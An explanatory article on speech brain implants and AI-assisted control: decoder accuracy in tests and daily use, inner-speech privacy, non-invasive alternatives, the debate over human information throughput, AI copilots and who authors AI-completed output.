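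A neural network then estimates which sound he is trying to make. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words ("cat" has three), as well as for silence and a "blank" option. The researchers know which sentence Harrell tried to say, but they have no clear recording of when he tried to make each sound, so they use a training method that needs only the order of the phonemes and infers the timing. The blank fills the stretches where no new phoneme begins.

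The phoneme estimates are too uncertain to be read off directly as words. Language models therefore search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the brain signals and ordinary English. In simplified form, the system looks for the word sequence *W* with the highest score, where

score(*W*) = log P(signals | *W*) + *α* log P(*W*).

The first term measures how well the words fit the signals, and the second how likely the words are in English. The weight *α* sets how much the second counts. If the network can't tell a *p* from a *b*, for example, the words "I swallowed the" make "pill" much more likely than "bill", but "I forgot the" would hardly help. So some of what appears on the screen is a guess based on what people usually say.

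Words appear while Harrell is still speaking, with a delay of about a fifth of a second. When he finishes, the system goes back over the whole sentence, and a large language model rescores the best candidates. With the newest decoder, this second pass typically takes 1.2 seconds for a sentence of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds for a longer one.

Harrell can then correct the text, using an eye tracker or a cursor that he moves with the implant, and rate how accurate it was. He can also have the computer read the sentence aloud in a voice resembling his own before ALS, or type it into whatever program he has open. The sentences he marks as correct become training data, which the decoder uses to keep adjusting in the background as brain signals drift from day to day. He starts a day with at most 20 practice sentences, and sometimes none.

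The final output of Harrell's implant is ordinary text, so a chatbot or an agent would get the same input from it as from a keyboard, apart from decoding errors.

### Harrell's use at home

For the first nine months, a researcher had to be there to connect the equipment, and Harrell used it for an average of 3.7 hours on the days he had a session. From day 281, after a change to the trial's terms, his family and carers could connect it without the research team. His use rose to 9.5 hours a day, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Better software presumably explains some of that rise, but a lot of it must come from no longer needing a researcher there.

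By the end of the study he had used it for more than 3,800 hours at home, the great majority of them with no researcher present. He had communicated 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute, about eight times his speed through an interpreter. He used the system to talk with his family, write emails and join video calls. The paper reports that he kept working full time, while Harrell writes that he now consults part time. He says he can do "everything a normal computer user does, just slower".

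The same electrodes let Harrell move a cursor and click. This surprised researchers, who had assumed they would need electrodes in the area that controls the hand. The team first told him to try to move his right hand as if it held a mouse. He later reported that he no longer thought about moving and just relied on "intuition".

When he selected squares in a 14 by 14 grid, the cursor reached 2.90 bits per second. The usual formula for such tests counts each correct choice among 196 squares as about 7.6 bits, so this rate equals about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. An eye tracker reached only 0.80 bits per second on the same grid. But on a grid of 36 much larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits per second against 1.67 for the cursor.

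Harrell's habits match these results. He mostly used his eyes for the large buttons in the implant's menus and kept the brain-controlled cursor for his personal computer, where the targets are small. His control channel therefore combines speech and hand movement decoded from the electrodes with an ordinary eye tracker.

The system is also inconvenient. Each morning, Harrell's wife spends about 20 minutes starting the computers, cleaning the skin around the sockets and plugging him in. The system can then run for up to 19 hours. The computers fill a wheeled rack, so he can't use the implant away from home. Harrell would like a portable system, no sockets in his head, and a decoder that turns brain activity directly into voice without producing text first.

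He also calls his routine with the implant a little boring, and takes this as a good sign.

### Why the test scores are higher than the everyday ones

In everyday use, only 53.3 percent of Harrell's sentences came out completely right without correction, although news coverage of him has featured an accuracy of 99 percent. He corrected a further 12.9 percent, and 26.1 percent were mostly right. Together these make up the 92 percent that Card and colleagues report as at least mostly correct after corrections.

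The simplest reason for the difference is that the test counts correct words, while the everyday figure counts sentences with no wrong words. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words, so if each word independently had a 99.2 percent chance of being right (the decoder's best test result), about 92 percent of sentences would be perfect. Word accuracy would have to be around 94 percent for only 53.3 percent of sentences to be perfect. This calculation is rough, since errors tend to come in clumps and the sentences varied enormously in length, with the longest perfectly decoded one running to 215 words.

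So the decoder probably did get more words wrong in daily life, partly because Harrell changed how he spoke. At first he made sounds as he tried to talk, a style that produced more than 99 percent accuracy in tests, at an average of 30.6 words a minute. Later he switched to mouthing the words because it was less tiring. Silent speech was faster in tests, at 49.7 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent.

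The study's two best-known figures come from different conditions. The 99 percent accuracy comes from a test using slow, voiced speech, while 56 words a minute is the participant's average in everyday use, much of it silent.

The conditions also differed. In the tests, Harrell repeated 50 to 200 sentences that researchers showed him on a screen. At home he said whatever he liked, sometimes late in a long day, and accuracy varied with fatigue, topic, speaking rate and sentence length. A later decoder was also better than the one he used for most of the study.

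Finally, only Harrell could know what he had meant to say at home, so the everyday figures depend on his ratings. The researchers asked him to mark a sentence as correct only if every word was exactly right, so "cat" in place of "cats" counted as an error. He rated a sentence "mostly correct" if about two-thirds of the words were right. One sentence he rated this way was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A friend might work out what went wrong there, but an instruction with similar errors would be risky to give an agent.

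The everyday figures are a more useful guide for someone directing an AI. If 94 percent of words are decoded correctly, a 50-word request would arrive without a mistake only about one time in twenty, compared with about two times in three at 99.2 percent. Harrell can fix errors before he sends a request, but the time that takes also counts.

### Newer speech implants

The first decoder to restore speech to a paralysed person appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of only 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Physics World gives the decoder's median speed as 15.2 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as its user's usual typing system. Two much faster implants followed in 2023, one from Stanford and one from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), but both got about one word in four wrong.

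In October 2026, Neuralink announced early results from VOICE, its trial for people who have lost the ability to speak. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The vocabulary was again 125,000 words, and 5.8 percent of the words were wrong.

| Implant | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | 15.2 | 25.6% | 50 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
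| UCSF, 2023 | 78 | about 25% | 1,024 |
| UC Davis (Harrell), 2026, voiced | 30.6 | under 1% | 125,000 |
| UC Davis (Harrell), 2026, silent | 49.7 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

These results come from different people doing different tasks, and a person's illness affects how fast they can try to speak. Even so, it is fairly clear that the top speed has hardly changed since 2023, while errors have fallen by a factor of four or more. Reducing errors is probably more important than increasing speed because, as Scientific American pointed out, an error in every fourth word limits how useful a decoder can be.

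Neuralink's result is hard to assess. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's announcement, notes that Neuralink released the figures on social media and at a medical conference, without publishing a full paper or saying what kind of task the participant was doing. 虎嗅网 adds that 75 words a minute could be a peak or an average, and that the participant may have known the sentences in advance. The type of task matters because Harrell was much more accurate in prompted tests than in conversation. If Neuralink's participant was repeating sentences from a screen, everyday performance will probably be lower.

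Still, getting this far in the first week is impressive. Harrell's team started even faster with a vocabulary of only 50 words, reporting in 2024 that their system reached 99.6 percent accuracy after half an hour in the first session. By the time of that report, it had reached 97 percent with the full vocabulary.

The company Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person with its Connexus implant had used it to speak in real time. She is a woman in her sixties from Michigan with a motor neuron disease, and her husband can still often understand her speech. Her first sentence in her own words, rather than one she was given to copy, was "Okay, I have a lot to say," and the system got every word right. She also used it to ask her grandchildren questions over the phone. The announcement gives no speed or overall error rate, and we can't judge how often the system fails from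 a few perfect sentences that the company selected.

The more significant difference may be that Connexus sits entirely under the skin and sends its data out wirelessly, which would deal with one of Harrell's complaints. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, calls the device "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI", and expects users to query and control AI models through it before long. Connecting a decoder to a chatbot is easier than getting the decoder to produce text.

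### Attempted movement and private thoughts

Reports often describe brain implants as reading thoughts. A 2026 Euronews headline, *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı*, says Neuralink has connected a human brain to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, describes the VOICE implant as converting imagined speech, but 虎嗅网 describes the same project as decoding the words a patient tries to say.

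Almost all the results so far come from attempted movement. Harrell moves his face as he mouths words, and his decoder picks up the commands behind those movements. He first controlled the cursor by trying to move his hand. In both cases he has decided to do something and is trying to do it. Someone who has a passing thought about the weekend doesn't normally try to say it.

Inner speech, the voice in which people talk to themselves silently, would be an attractive control channel because attempted speech is tiring for people with ALS. But the brain doesn't fully separate the two. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in an MRI scanner to repeat simple syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. The louder the inner voice seemed, the more active the brain's speech motor areas were. An electrode placed there to record attempted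 speech could therefore pick up some inner speech too.

In the Stanford-led *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied inner speech in four people who had electrodes in their motor cortex. Inner speech produced patterns much like those of attempted speech, but weaker. When participants imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them, a decoder could turn the sentences into text in real time. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got about 74 percent of words right at best, similar to the accuracy for attempted speech in 2023 but far below Harrell's results.

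The participants in that experiment were imagining those words on purpose. To see whether a decoder could also pick up thoughts nobody had asked for, the researchers had participants count coloured shapes on a screen. Most people count in words, and traces of the numbers showed up in the decoded signals. This shows that an implant meant for speech can pick up words a person never intended to communicate, though it is a long way from reading someone's mind, since the researchers knew roughly what to look for.

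The researchers tried two ways to stop decoders from revealing inner speech that a person didn't mean to share. Attempted and inner speech produce similar patterns, but the researchers found a component of the signal that reflects the intention to move. This let them train a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. That wouldn't work for a decoder of inner speech, so they kept it locked until the person imagined a password that was unlikely to come up by accident. The system recognised the password, "chitty chitty bang bang", more than 98 percent of the time.

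Both methods seem good enough to stop most accidental leaks, but the password protects people only while the decoder is locked. Someone dictating an email will often try out a sentence in their head and then decide not to send it, and an unlocked decoder could have trouble telling the draft from the message. Paradromics similarly notes that people rehearse and refine language internally before they speak. This rehearsal stays private by default when people use a keyboard.

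Neither method protects against whoever controls the recordings. A company that stored the raw signals could later use them to train a different decoder that lacks the safeguards. Harrell's system partly addresses this with a privacy mode, which he can switch on at any time to stop the system from saving his data. Otherwise it saves everything so that the decoder can learn from the data.

In its first participant, Paradromics has also found distinct patterns for attempted speech, imagined speech, listening, and preparing to speak. If these patterns stay distinct in more people and over longer periods, it should get easier to keep private speech out of a decoder. The same data would presumably make inner speech easier to decode.

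### Methods without brain surgery

Brain implants are placed inside the skull because the skull degrades the signal. Scalp EEG, which records voltages from electrodes on the head, is cheap and has long been used in research. But by the time the activity reaches the scalp, signals from neighbouring areas have blurred together and the bone has filtered out the higher frequencies. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* adds that usable recordings also require rubbing away some skin during routine setup, which few people would want to do regularly.

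Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce, which the skull distorts much less than the electrical signals that EEG measures. A study that Meta released in 2025 allows a fairly direct comparison of the two. Thirty-five healthy volunteers typed short sentences on a keyboard while the researchers tried to work out the letters from brain activity alone. With MEG, the decoder got 32 percent of characters wrong on average, and 19 percent for the best participants. With EEG, it got 67 percent wrong, an error rate too high for writing.

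Those error rates are per character rather than per word, so even the MEG result is much worse than any recent implant's. The system also produced text only after the person had finished the sentence. MEG scanners are huge and need a magnetically shielded room, and the person has to keep still. The volunteers were actually moving their fingers, so the system was again decoding movement. A company such as Conduit, which hopes to turn thoughts into text without surgery, needs far better results from a device that people can wear.

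Ultrasound, the method Merge Labs is pursuing, has produced modest results so far. In 2023, researchers at Caltech used it to predict which of eight directions a monkey was planning to move in. Their method tracked changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons. It didn't require electrodes in the brain, but it still required surgery to make an opening in the skull. Nobody has yet used ultrasound to decode sentences from a person at close to the speed of an implant.

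The most practical option for healthy people is a wristband that records from the muscles instead of the brain. When someone moves a finger, the signal from the brain produces electrical activity in the forearm muscles, which the band can detect even if the movement is very small. In 2025 Meta's researchers reported that people wearing such a band could write at 20.9 words a minute by making handwriting movements. It worked for new users without individual calibration, which no speech implant has done. Meta now sells a wristband of this kind to control its smart glasses.

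Writing with the wristband is still slower than typing on a phone, which the 2025 review puts at 36 words a minute. But the person needs no screen to type on and can use it discreetly. The wristband is of little use to someone like Harrell, because the signals have to reach the muscles.

The methods that need no surgery either work badly for language or depend on working muscles. For people who can't speak or move, implants are currently far better than any other method. For everyone else, the wristband is probably the only non-surgical method that competes with a keyboard, and mainly where a keyboard is awkward to use.

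### Approvals and what keeps healthy people from using implants

As of July 2025, no regulator had approved an implant of this kind for ordinary medical use. China approved NEO in March 2026 to help with hand movement, but that gives little indication of when a speech implant might be approved.

In the United States, speech implants are still in early feasibility studies, in which a company may test an unapproved device in a few people, mainly to see whether it is safe. VOICE is planned for about six participants. Its main measure is the number of harmful events linked to the device or the surgery over 12 months, and how well participants can speak with the device is a secondary measure. Paradromics got permission for its feasibility study in November 2025. The pivotal trial that Neuralink announced a year later is a bigger step towards approval.

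The number of people in these trials is growing quickly from a very low base. Human Progress, quoting a Reuters report, says that Neuralink went from 12 participants one September to 21 by the second anniversary of its first human tests, and it has since passed 30. But more participants won't be enough if the trials don't measure the right things. Of the 112 studies in the 2025 review, 69.6 percent reported how well the decoder worked, and only 17.9 percent measured a clinical outcome, such as whether people became more independent. The US regulator has pointed out that an appropriate measure is missing, and it can hardly judge from words per minute whether a device's benefits justify brain surgery.

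Durability is another open question. More than 90 percent of Harrell's electrodes could still detect neurons firing at the end of the study, but Neuralink's early implants did much worse. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported in 2024 that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second participant were providing signals, and that 80 to 85 percent had failed in the first. The company has had two years to improve on this, and it would need to before many people bought an implant for convenience. 虎嗅网 also points to the cost of surgery, maintenance and training, and nobody has settled who will pay for them.

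Even if engineers solved all of these problems and produced a cheap, wireless implant that lasted for decades, Bostrom's objection that an implant has to outperform a healthy body would still apply to speech. Current decoders pick up the command to speak, which a healthy person can carry out without an implant.

People talk at about 160 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as the fastest implant so far. That implant is already faster than typing on a phone, but so is dictating to the phone.

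For a healthy user, the main attraction of an implant would be silence. They could mouth the words, as Harrell does, and give instructions on a train without anyone hearing. But a camera or sensors on the face might pick up those mouth movements without surgery. The case for an implant in a healthy person therefore seems to depend on inner speech, where decoders make the most mistakes and keeping thoughts private is hardest.

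Error rates in decoding attempted speech fell from about 24 percent to a few percent in three years. Decoding of inner speech, the words people only imagine saying, may well improve as fast, since the same methods might work for it. It is less clear who would take part in the trials. The VOICE trial is open only to adults who have a severe and irreversible speech impairment and limited use of their arms, so we won't learn much from it about what an implant could do for someone who can already talk and type.

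## Whether the speed of the channel is what limits people

The argument for a direct link to the brain depends on the premise that people think much faster than they can type or speak. If that is true, a faster channel would let them communicate much more than they can now, but otherwise it would be idle most of the time while they worked out what to say.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) makes the best-known case against the premise. It estimates that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

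### Where the figure of 10 bits per second comes from

The estimate is of throughput, the information a person conveys per second through choices that affect the task. Zheng and Meister begin with a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. If a word has five characters, the typist produces ten characters a second. Each would carry nearly five bits if all letters were equally likely, but English is so predictable that someone who has read the text so far can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English adds only about one bit. So the typist's throughput is

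2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The count excludes how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Typists also depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Speech is slightly faster. The recommended pace for narrating a presentation is 160 words a minute, or about 13 bits per second by the same formula.

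To test whether these figures only reflect slow fingers and mouths, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information while hardly moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the main limit, the turning should take much longer.

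Memory contests give similar results. The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is 17.7 bits per second.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concludes that neither the fingers nor the larynx severely limits output, since people take information in at about the rate they give it out. This is good evidence that the body isn't holding back a much faster flow of information. It is weaker evidence about thought itself, because these tests can count only what a contestant later reproduces, and nobody has measured the speed of thoughts that leave no trace in behaviour.

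Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". At any moment a person could do or think any of about a thousand things, so it feels as if they could do them all at once, but they do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, and suggest he could just use a telephone. Nobody has tested this prediction, because Neuralink's participants all have serious medical conditions.

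### Higher estimates and what counts as information

Some estimates are several times higher. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 bits per second for speech, from a study of 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects others, including 40 for conscious processing as a whole and one researcher's estimates of 52 for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. Xie and Alanwar consider such estimates accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

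Much of the disagreement is probably about how to count bits. Speech at 160 words a minute is 13 bits per second if each character carries one bit, and 40 if each carries three. A letter of English carries roughly three bits for someone who has seen only the two letters before it, and one bit for someone who has read the whole passage before it. So an estimate that takes less account of context gives a higher rate for the same speech.

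Using one bit per character throughout makes the comparison fairer. Xie and Alanwar report that people read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which comes to about 20 bits per second. People can therefore take in language about one and a half times as fast as they speak it, and speaking may slow thought a little.

Even the highest estimates give the merge little support. Musk himself says people communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second. If someone thought at 50 bits per second and could speak at only 13, a perfect link would let them communicate about four times as fast. That would be useful, but advocates of a merge hope for a speedup of hundreds or thousands of times. The most extreme claim that Zheng and Meister discuss is a 1970 report of a person who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, which would take about 100 bits per second, but no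 supporting reports have appeared since.

Another objection is that this way of counting leaves out most of what the brain does. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a person conveys by typing. Zheng and Meister agree, and regard the gap between the eye's rate and the typing rate as a major puzzle for neuroscience.

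Matt Angle of Paradromics raises a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He works with a range of 10 to 50 bits per second and adds an argument in its favour. Describing a person's posture ten times a second, with 14 groups of joints each in one of ten positions, takes about 465 bits per second, so the body could express far more than the mind seems to decide. But he denies, for two reasons, that the mind's low rate makes high-bandwidth implants pointless.

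A decoder needs a lot of data to extract a little information, which is why researchers want more electrodes even for an output of a few bits per second. Similarly, a speed camera has to take a detailed picture to read a number plate, although the number is only a few characters long.

People also care about more than completing tasks. Angle imagines a fairground game where a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot and score just as well, but would miss the fun of throwing the ball.

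Angle has a commercial interest in implants, but this is a good reason to restore people's movement and sight as fully as possible. It matters less for directing AI, because someone who asks an agent for a report usually wants the report, not the experience of writing it. Angle grants that if only completing tasks mattered, today's implants would already carry enough data for people to act through robots and chat.

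### Recording more signals does not make people decide faster

People often use the word "bandwidth" for several things at once. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three of them:

- how much brain activity a device records;
- how many different brain states a decoder can tell apart;
- how fast the person can produce expressions that they recognise as their own and confirm.

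An increase in any of these can help with the next, but Jiang argues that they grow at different rates. Harrell's speech implant shows how much they differ. Its electrodes take 7.7 million measurements a second, its decoder works from 25,600 numbers a second, and it produces text at 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second. Doubling the number of electrodes might well reduce the errors, but it wouldn't make Harrell decide what to say twice as fast.

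Jiang expects better implants to bring large gains at first, because they bypass damaged nerves and spare people the effort of moving. After that, progress should depend increasingly on how quickly the person forms and confirms the next thing they want to say. Speech implants have recently become much more accurate but hardly any faster, which fits this prediction. But that could also be because researchers had good reason to work on errors first, and because a decoder of attempted speech can't go faster than its user tries to talk.

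Confirmation could even become harder as decoders improve. Someone choosing a word may consider several, and someone about to reach for a cup may decide not to. A device that records more of the brain will pick up more of these rejected words and cancelled movements. Using them to predict what the person wants could save the person some work, but the person may also have to reject more things they never meant to say.

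Jiang also explains how such a slow stream of decisions can produce complicated behaviour. A skilled cube solver decides only which face to turn next or which practised sequence to use, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism determine the details of each turn. Language works similarly. A colleague who knows which room, for whom and when can make a complete booking from the four words "Book the usual room". An agent that knows the same things can too, so the number of bits in a request is a poor guide to how much work it starts.

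Jiang leaves open the possibility of a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, since every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. The argument against it is mainly evolutionary. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms kept nearly the same timing, perhaps because muscles still worked at the same speed. A mind that evolved to control a body may not have needed to run much faster than that body. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't replace measuring how fast such a stream could run.

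### How much time a faster channel would save

At five characters per word and one bit per character, words per minute divided by 12 gives bits per second. The table applies this to several channels and shows how long each would take to send a 200-word instruction, excluding time spent on corrections.

| Channel | Words a minute | Bits per second | Time for 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 13.3 | 1 min 15 s |
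| Skilled typing | 120 | 10.0 | 1 min 40 s |
| Neuralink's speech implant, early result | 75 | 6.3 | 2 min 40 s |
| Harrell's implant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 | 3 min 34 s |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 | 5 min 33 s |
| Meta's wristband | 20.9 | 1.7 | 9 min 34 s |
| Harrell through an interpreter | 6.8 | 0.6 | 29 min 25 s |

The speed of the channel clearly limited Harrell. At the everyday speed that Card and colleagues measured, he could give an instruction in under four minutes that used to take him half an hour. For someone who can talk, the same implant would be slower than speaking.

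Suppose an agent takes the 200 words and works on its own for four hours. Speaking the instruction takes about 0.5 percent of the total time, and sending it by Harrell's implant takes about 1.5 percent. Even an infinitely fast link would save a speaker only 75 seconds.

People also have to work out what to say, which is probably slower than saying it. In Petridis and colleagues' study, professionals spent 20 minutes describing a project for an AI and wrote 346 words on average. That is 17 words a minute, or 1.4 bits per second, slower than every channel in the table except the interpreter. The researchers set the length of the session, so participants had no reason to hurry. But typing 346 words at a modest 40 words a minute takes less than nine minutes, so they presumably spent more than half the time thinking.

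A faster channel may help most when one person directs many agents at once. If each of 50 agents needs a new 200-word instruction every four hours, speaking the instructions takes just over an hour, while sending them at 56 words a minute takes about three hours. But a person who composes instructions at 17 words a minute needs nearly 12 minutes for each, and so could keep only about 20 agents busy, however fast the channel is.

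Speed matters much more if the person has to steer. Someone guiding a robot arm that moves at four centimetres a second might say "now" when the gripper is above a cup. At normal speaking speed the word takes about 0.4 seconds, and the arm moves about 1.5 centimetres. At the implant's 56 words a minute it takes 1.1 seconds, and the arm moves 4.3 centimetres. If the gripper has to be within 2.5 centimetres of the cup, the spoken command works but the implant's is too late, even before allowing for the decoder's delay. A longer correction, such as "a bit further left", takes 4.3 seconds by implant, and the arm moves about 17 centimetres in that time.

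A fast channel is most valuable when a machine needs constant guidance. Better AI reduces that need by letting people hand over whole tasks. It can also interpret signals too weak to steer the machine on their own.

### How AI makes up for a weak signal

In shared control, the person gives a partial signal and an AI infers and completes the action. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at UCLA tried this with a cap of scalp electrodes. Three healthy people and a man who couldn't move his legs used the system. The man moved a cursor left by trying to move his left leg, right by trying to move his right leg, up by trying to move both, and down by keeping still.

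A decoder turned the signals into cursor movements, and an AI "copilot" took those movements, but not the brain activity, as input. The copilot estimated how likely the person was to want each possible target, then pulled the cursor towards the more likely ones. The team trained it on simulated cursor movements, so it didn't need hours of recordings from people.

The participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for half a second. According to a later review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot let healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. In Lee and colleagues' preprint, which gives slightly larger gains, the copilot helped mainly after people reached the target. They first touched it hardly any sooner, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

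Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits, but keeping a cursor inside a small circle takes constant fine corrections, which the scalp signal was too noisy to provide. The copilot made most of these corrections, so the brain signal mainly had to convey the choice of target.

The second task used a robot arm. A camera and an image-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The arm automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of one, and put it down when it came that close to a cross. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI and couldn't complete the task without it. On average, 93 percent of his blocks ended up in the right place.

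That figure includes blocks he first put in the wrong place and then moved. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), also reports a stricter test with one block at a time and no second chances. He succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without it. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but their signals weren't clear enough to continue. So the copilot helped a lot for someone whose brain signals already suited the system, but the combination was still far from reliable.

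Someone could tell a robot to move all four blocks by saying "Yellow block to orange cross, blue to pink, red to blue, green to yellow," which takes about five seconds. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can hear and speak, and could tell a robotic exoskeleton "sip beer" instead of steering it. Lee and colleagues reply that speech is less precise, responsive and discreet than decoding movements. They are right about someone steering a cursor by calling out "left, left, up". But a robot that understands the whole sentence about the blocks would need no steering, so the advantage of decoding movements should shrink as robots improve.

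Shared control also works best when the person has only a few possible targets. Free drawing has no set targets for the copilot to predict, so the person has only the unaided signal. Even when the targets are clear, a copilot that predicts the wrong one pulls the cursor away from the one the person wants.

Language models can help with spelling, as the copilot helps with pointing. In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a grid of letters flash on a screen, and a scalp cap detects the brain's response when the letter the person wants lights up. Spelling a sentence this way is slow. *ChatBCI* (2024) adds word suggestions from a language model, which reduced keystrokes by 81 percent when people made up their own sentences. *MindChat* (2025) uses GPT-4o to suggest whole sentences as well as words.

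ChatBCI's users reached 64.76 bits per minute, or about 1.1 bits per second. Even this figure overstates the speller's speed relative to a typist's, because it counts each selection as a choice among 28 equally likely options, worth up to 4.8 bits, while Zheng and Meister count a letter of English as one bit.

A language model can't make up for a missing signal. *When More Is Not Better* (2026) tested combinations of spelling methods on recordings from ten people. Language models made the results worse when the decoder wasn't adapted well enough to the person, and calibrating the decoder to that person removed most of the harm. This makes sense because a system that can't detect which letter someone wants will default to the letter that usually comes next, which may produce good English that the person never chose.

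Neuralink has applied the same idea to a whole computer. In October 2026 it showed a participant in its VOICE trial giving a task to an agent built on Grok (Губайловский, *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*). The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by what he wanted, and the agent took control of the screen and opened YouTube. Neuralink's engineers built this and seven other features in 72 hours while staying at his home.

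As 凤凰网 explains, someone who steers a cursor by thought may need dozens or hundreds of small actions to finish a task and has to watch all of them. With an agent, one sentence can replace them all, with no extra electrodes. This could help a person with an implant more than a much faster decoder would. Opening YouTube is an easy test, though, and there is no reported success rate. The agent would also save someone with a keyboard the same steps, so most of this gain comes from the AI rather than from its connection to the brain.

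### Who wrote the result

The more the AI fills in, the less of the result comes from the person. By Zheng and Meister's measure, a 200-word instruction carries about 1,000 bits and a 10,000-word report carries about 50,000. If an agent writes that report from that instruction, the person supplied at most 2 percent of the information in it. But some choices matter far more than others, and the person may have made all the important ones. People have also long put their names to speeches written by others.

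Implants raise a newer problem, because an AI may write the sentence that a person appears to be saying. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, recommends that systems which paraphrase or continue what someone says should describe their output as "co-expression, not literal transcription". It also recommends that these systems show a confidence level for each part of the output and let people quickly undo it or limit how much the model completes.

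Some proposals would have the AI infer even more. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) describes a system in which a language model would use motor cortex activity, along with the patient's medical history, personal writing and surroundings, to form the hypothesis that the patient wants a drink of water. The paper warns of "agency erosion in translation", meaning that each step could distort what the person intended. The patient might be happy with a correct guess, but it would be strange to say that they had asked for water.

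Jiang argues that content becomes someone's expression when they recognise it, confirm it and can take responsibility for it. This is a sensible rule for responsibility, since someone who reads and signs a letter drafted by an assistant is answerable for its contents. It is a less reliable guide to what the person would have said themselves. Suppose a patient wants to say that she is tired of visitors, and the speller offers "I'm tired and want to sleep." She might accept this as close enough, and her family would think she only needed sleep.

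*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that confirmation can prevent an unwanted utterance but also takes time and can interrupt a conversation. People who have already waited a minute to make a joke may prefer a slightly wrong version to waiting longer for the right one.

The usual tests could easily miss this. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that better performance can hide a loss of control, and argues for measuring how closely the output matches what the person intended. In free conversation, only the user knows what they meant to say, so a speller that produces fluent, plausible text could look excellent even if it is often wrong.

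People may also feel that AI-completed work isn't theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites research on AI-assisted writing in which users sometimes felt the text was less their own, even when they had asked for it and made the final decisions. Musk expected merging with AI to have the opposite effect. The users in that research had ordinary software, and a brain link might feel different, but requesting and approving a text evidently isn't always enough to make it feel like one's own.

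Angle makes a similar point about movement. He accepts AI copilots as a temporary solution but says they take away people's agency, the sense of being the driver rather than the passenger. How much this matters depends on the task. Far more people would mind an AI choosing the words of an apology to their daughter than filling in their tax form.

People with the slowest channels are likely to accept the most suggestions they don't quite want. ChatBCI's suggestions saved 81 percent of keystrokes, so someone who spelled every word would need about five times as many. A person who can talk can reject a suggestion and say something else in a few seconds. For someone who relies on a speller, a faster channel would be valuable even if the AI's suggestions were usually right, because the wrong ones would be easier to overrule.

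## Whether people can check and stop what they have set in motion

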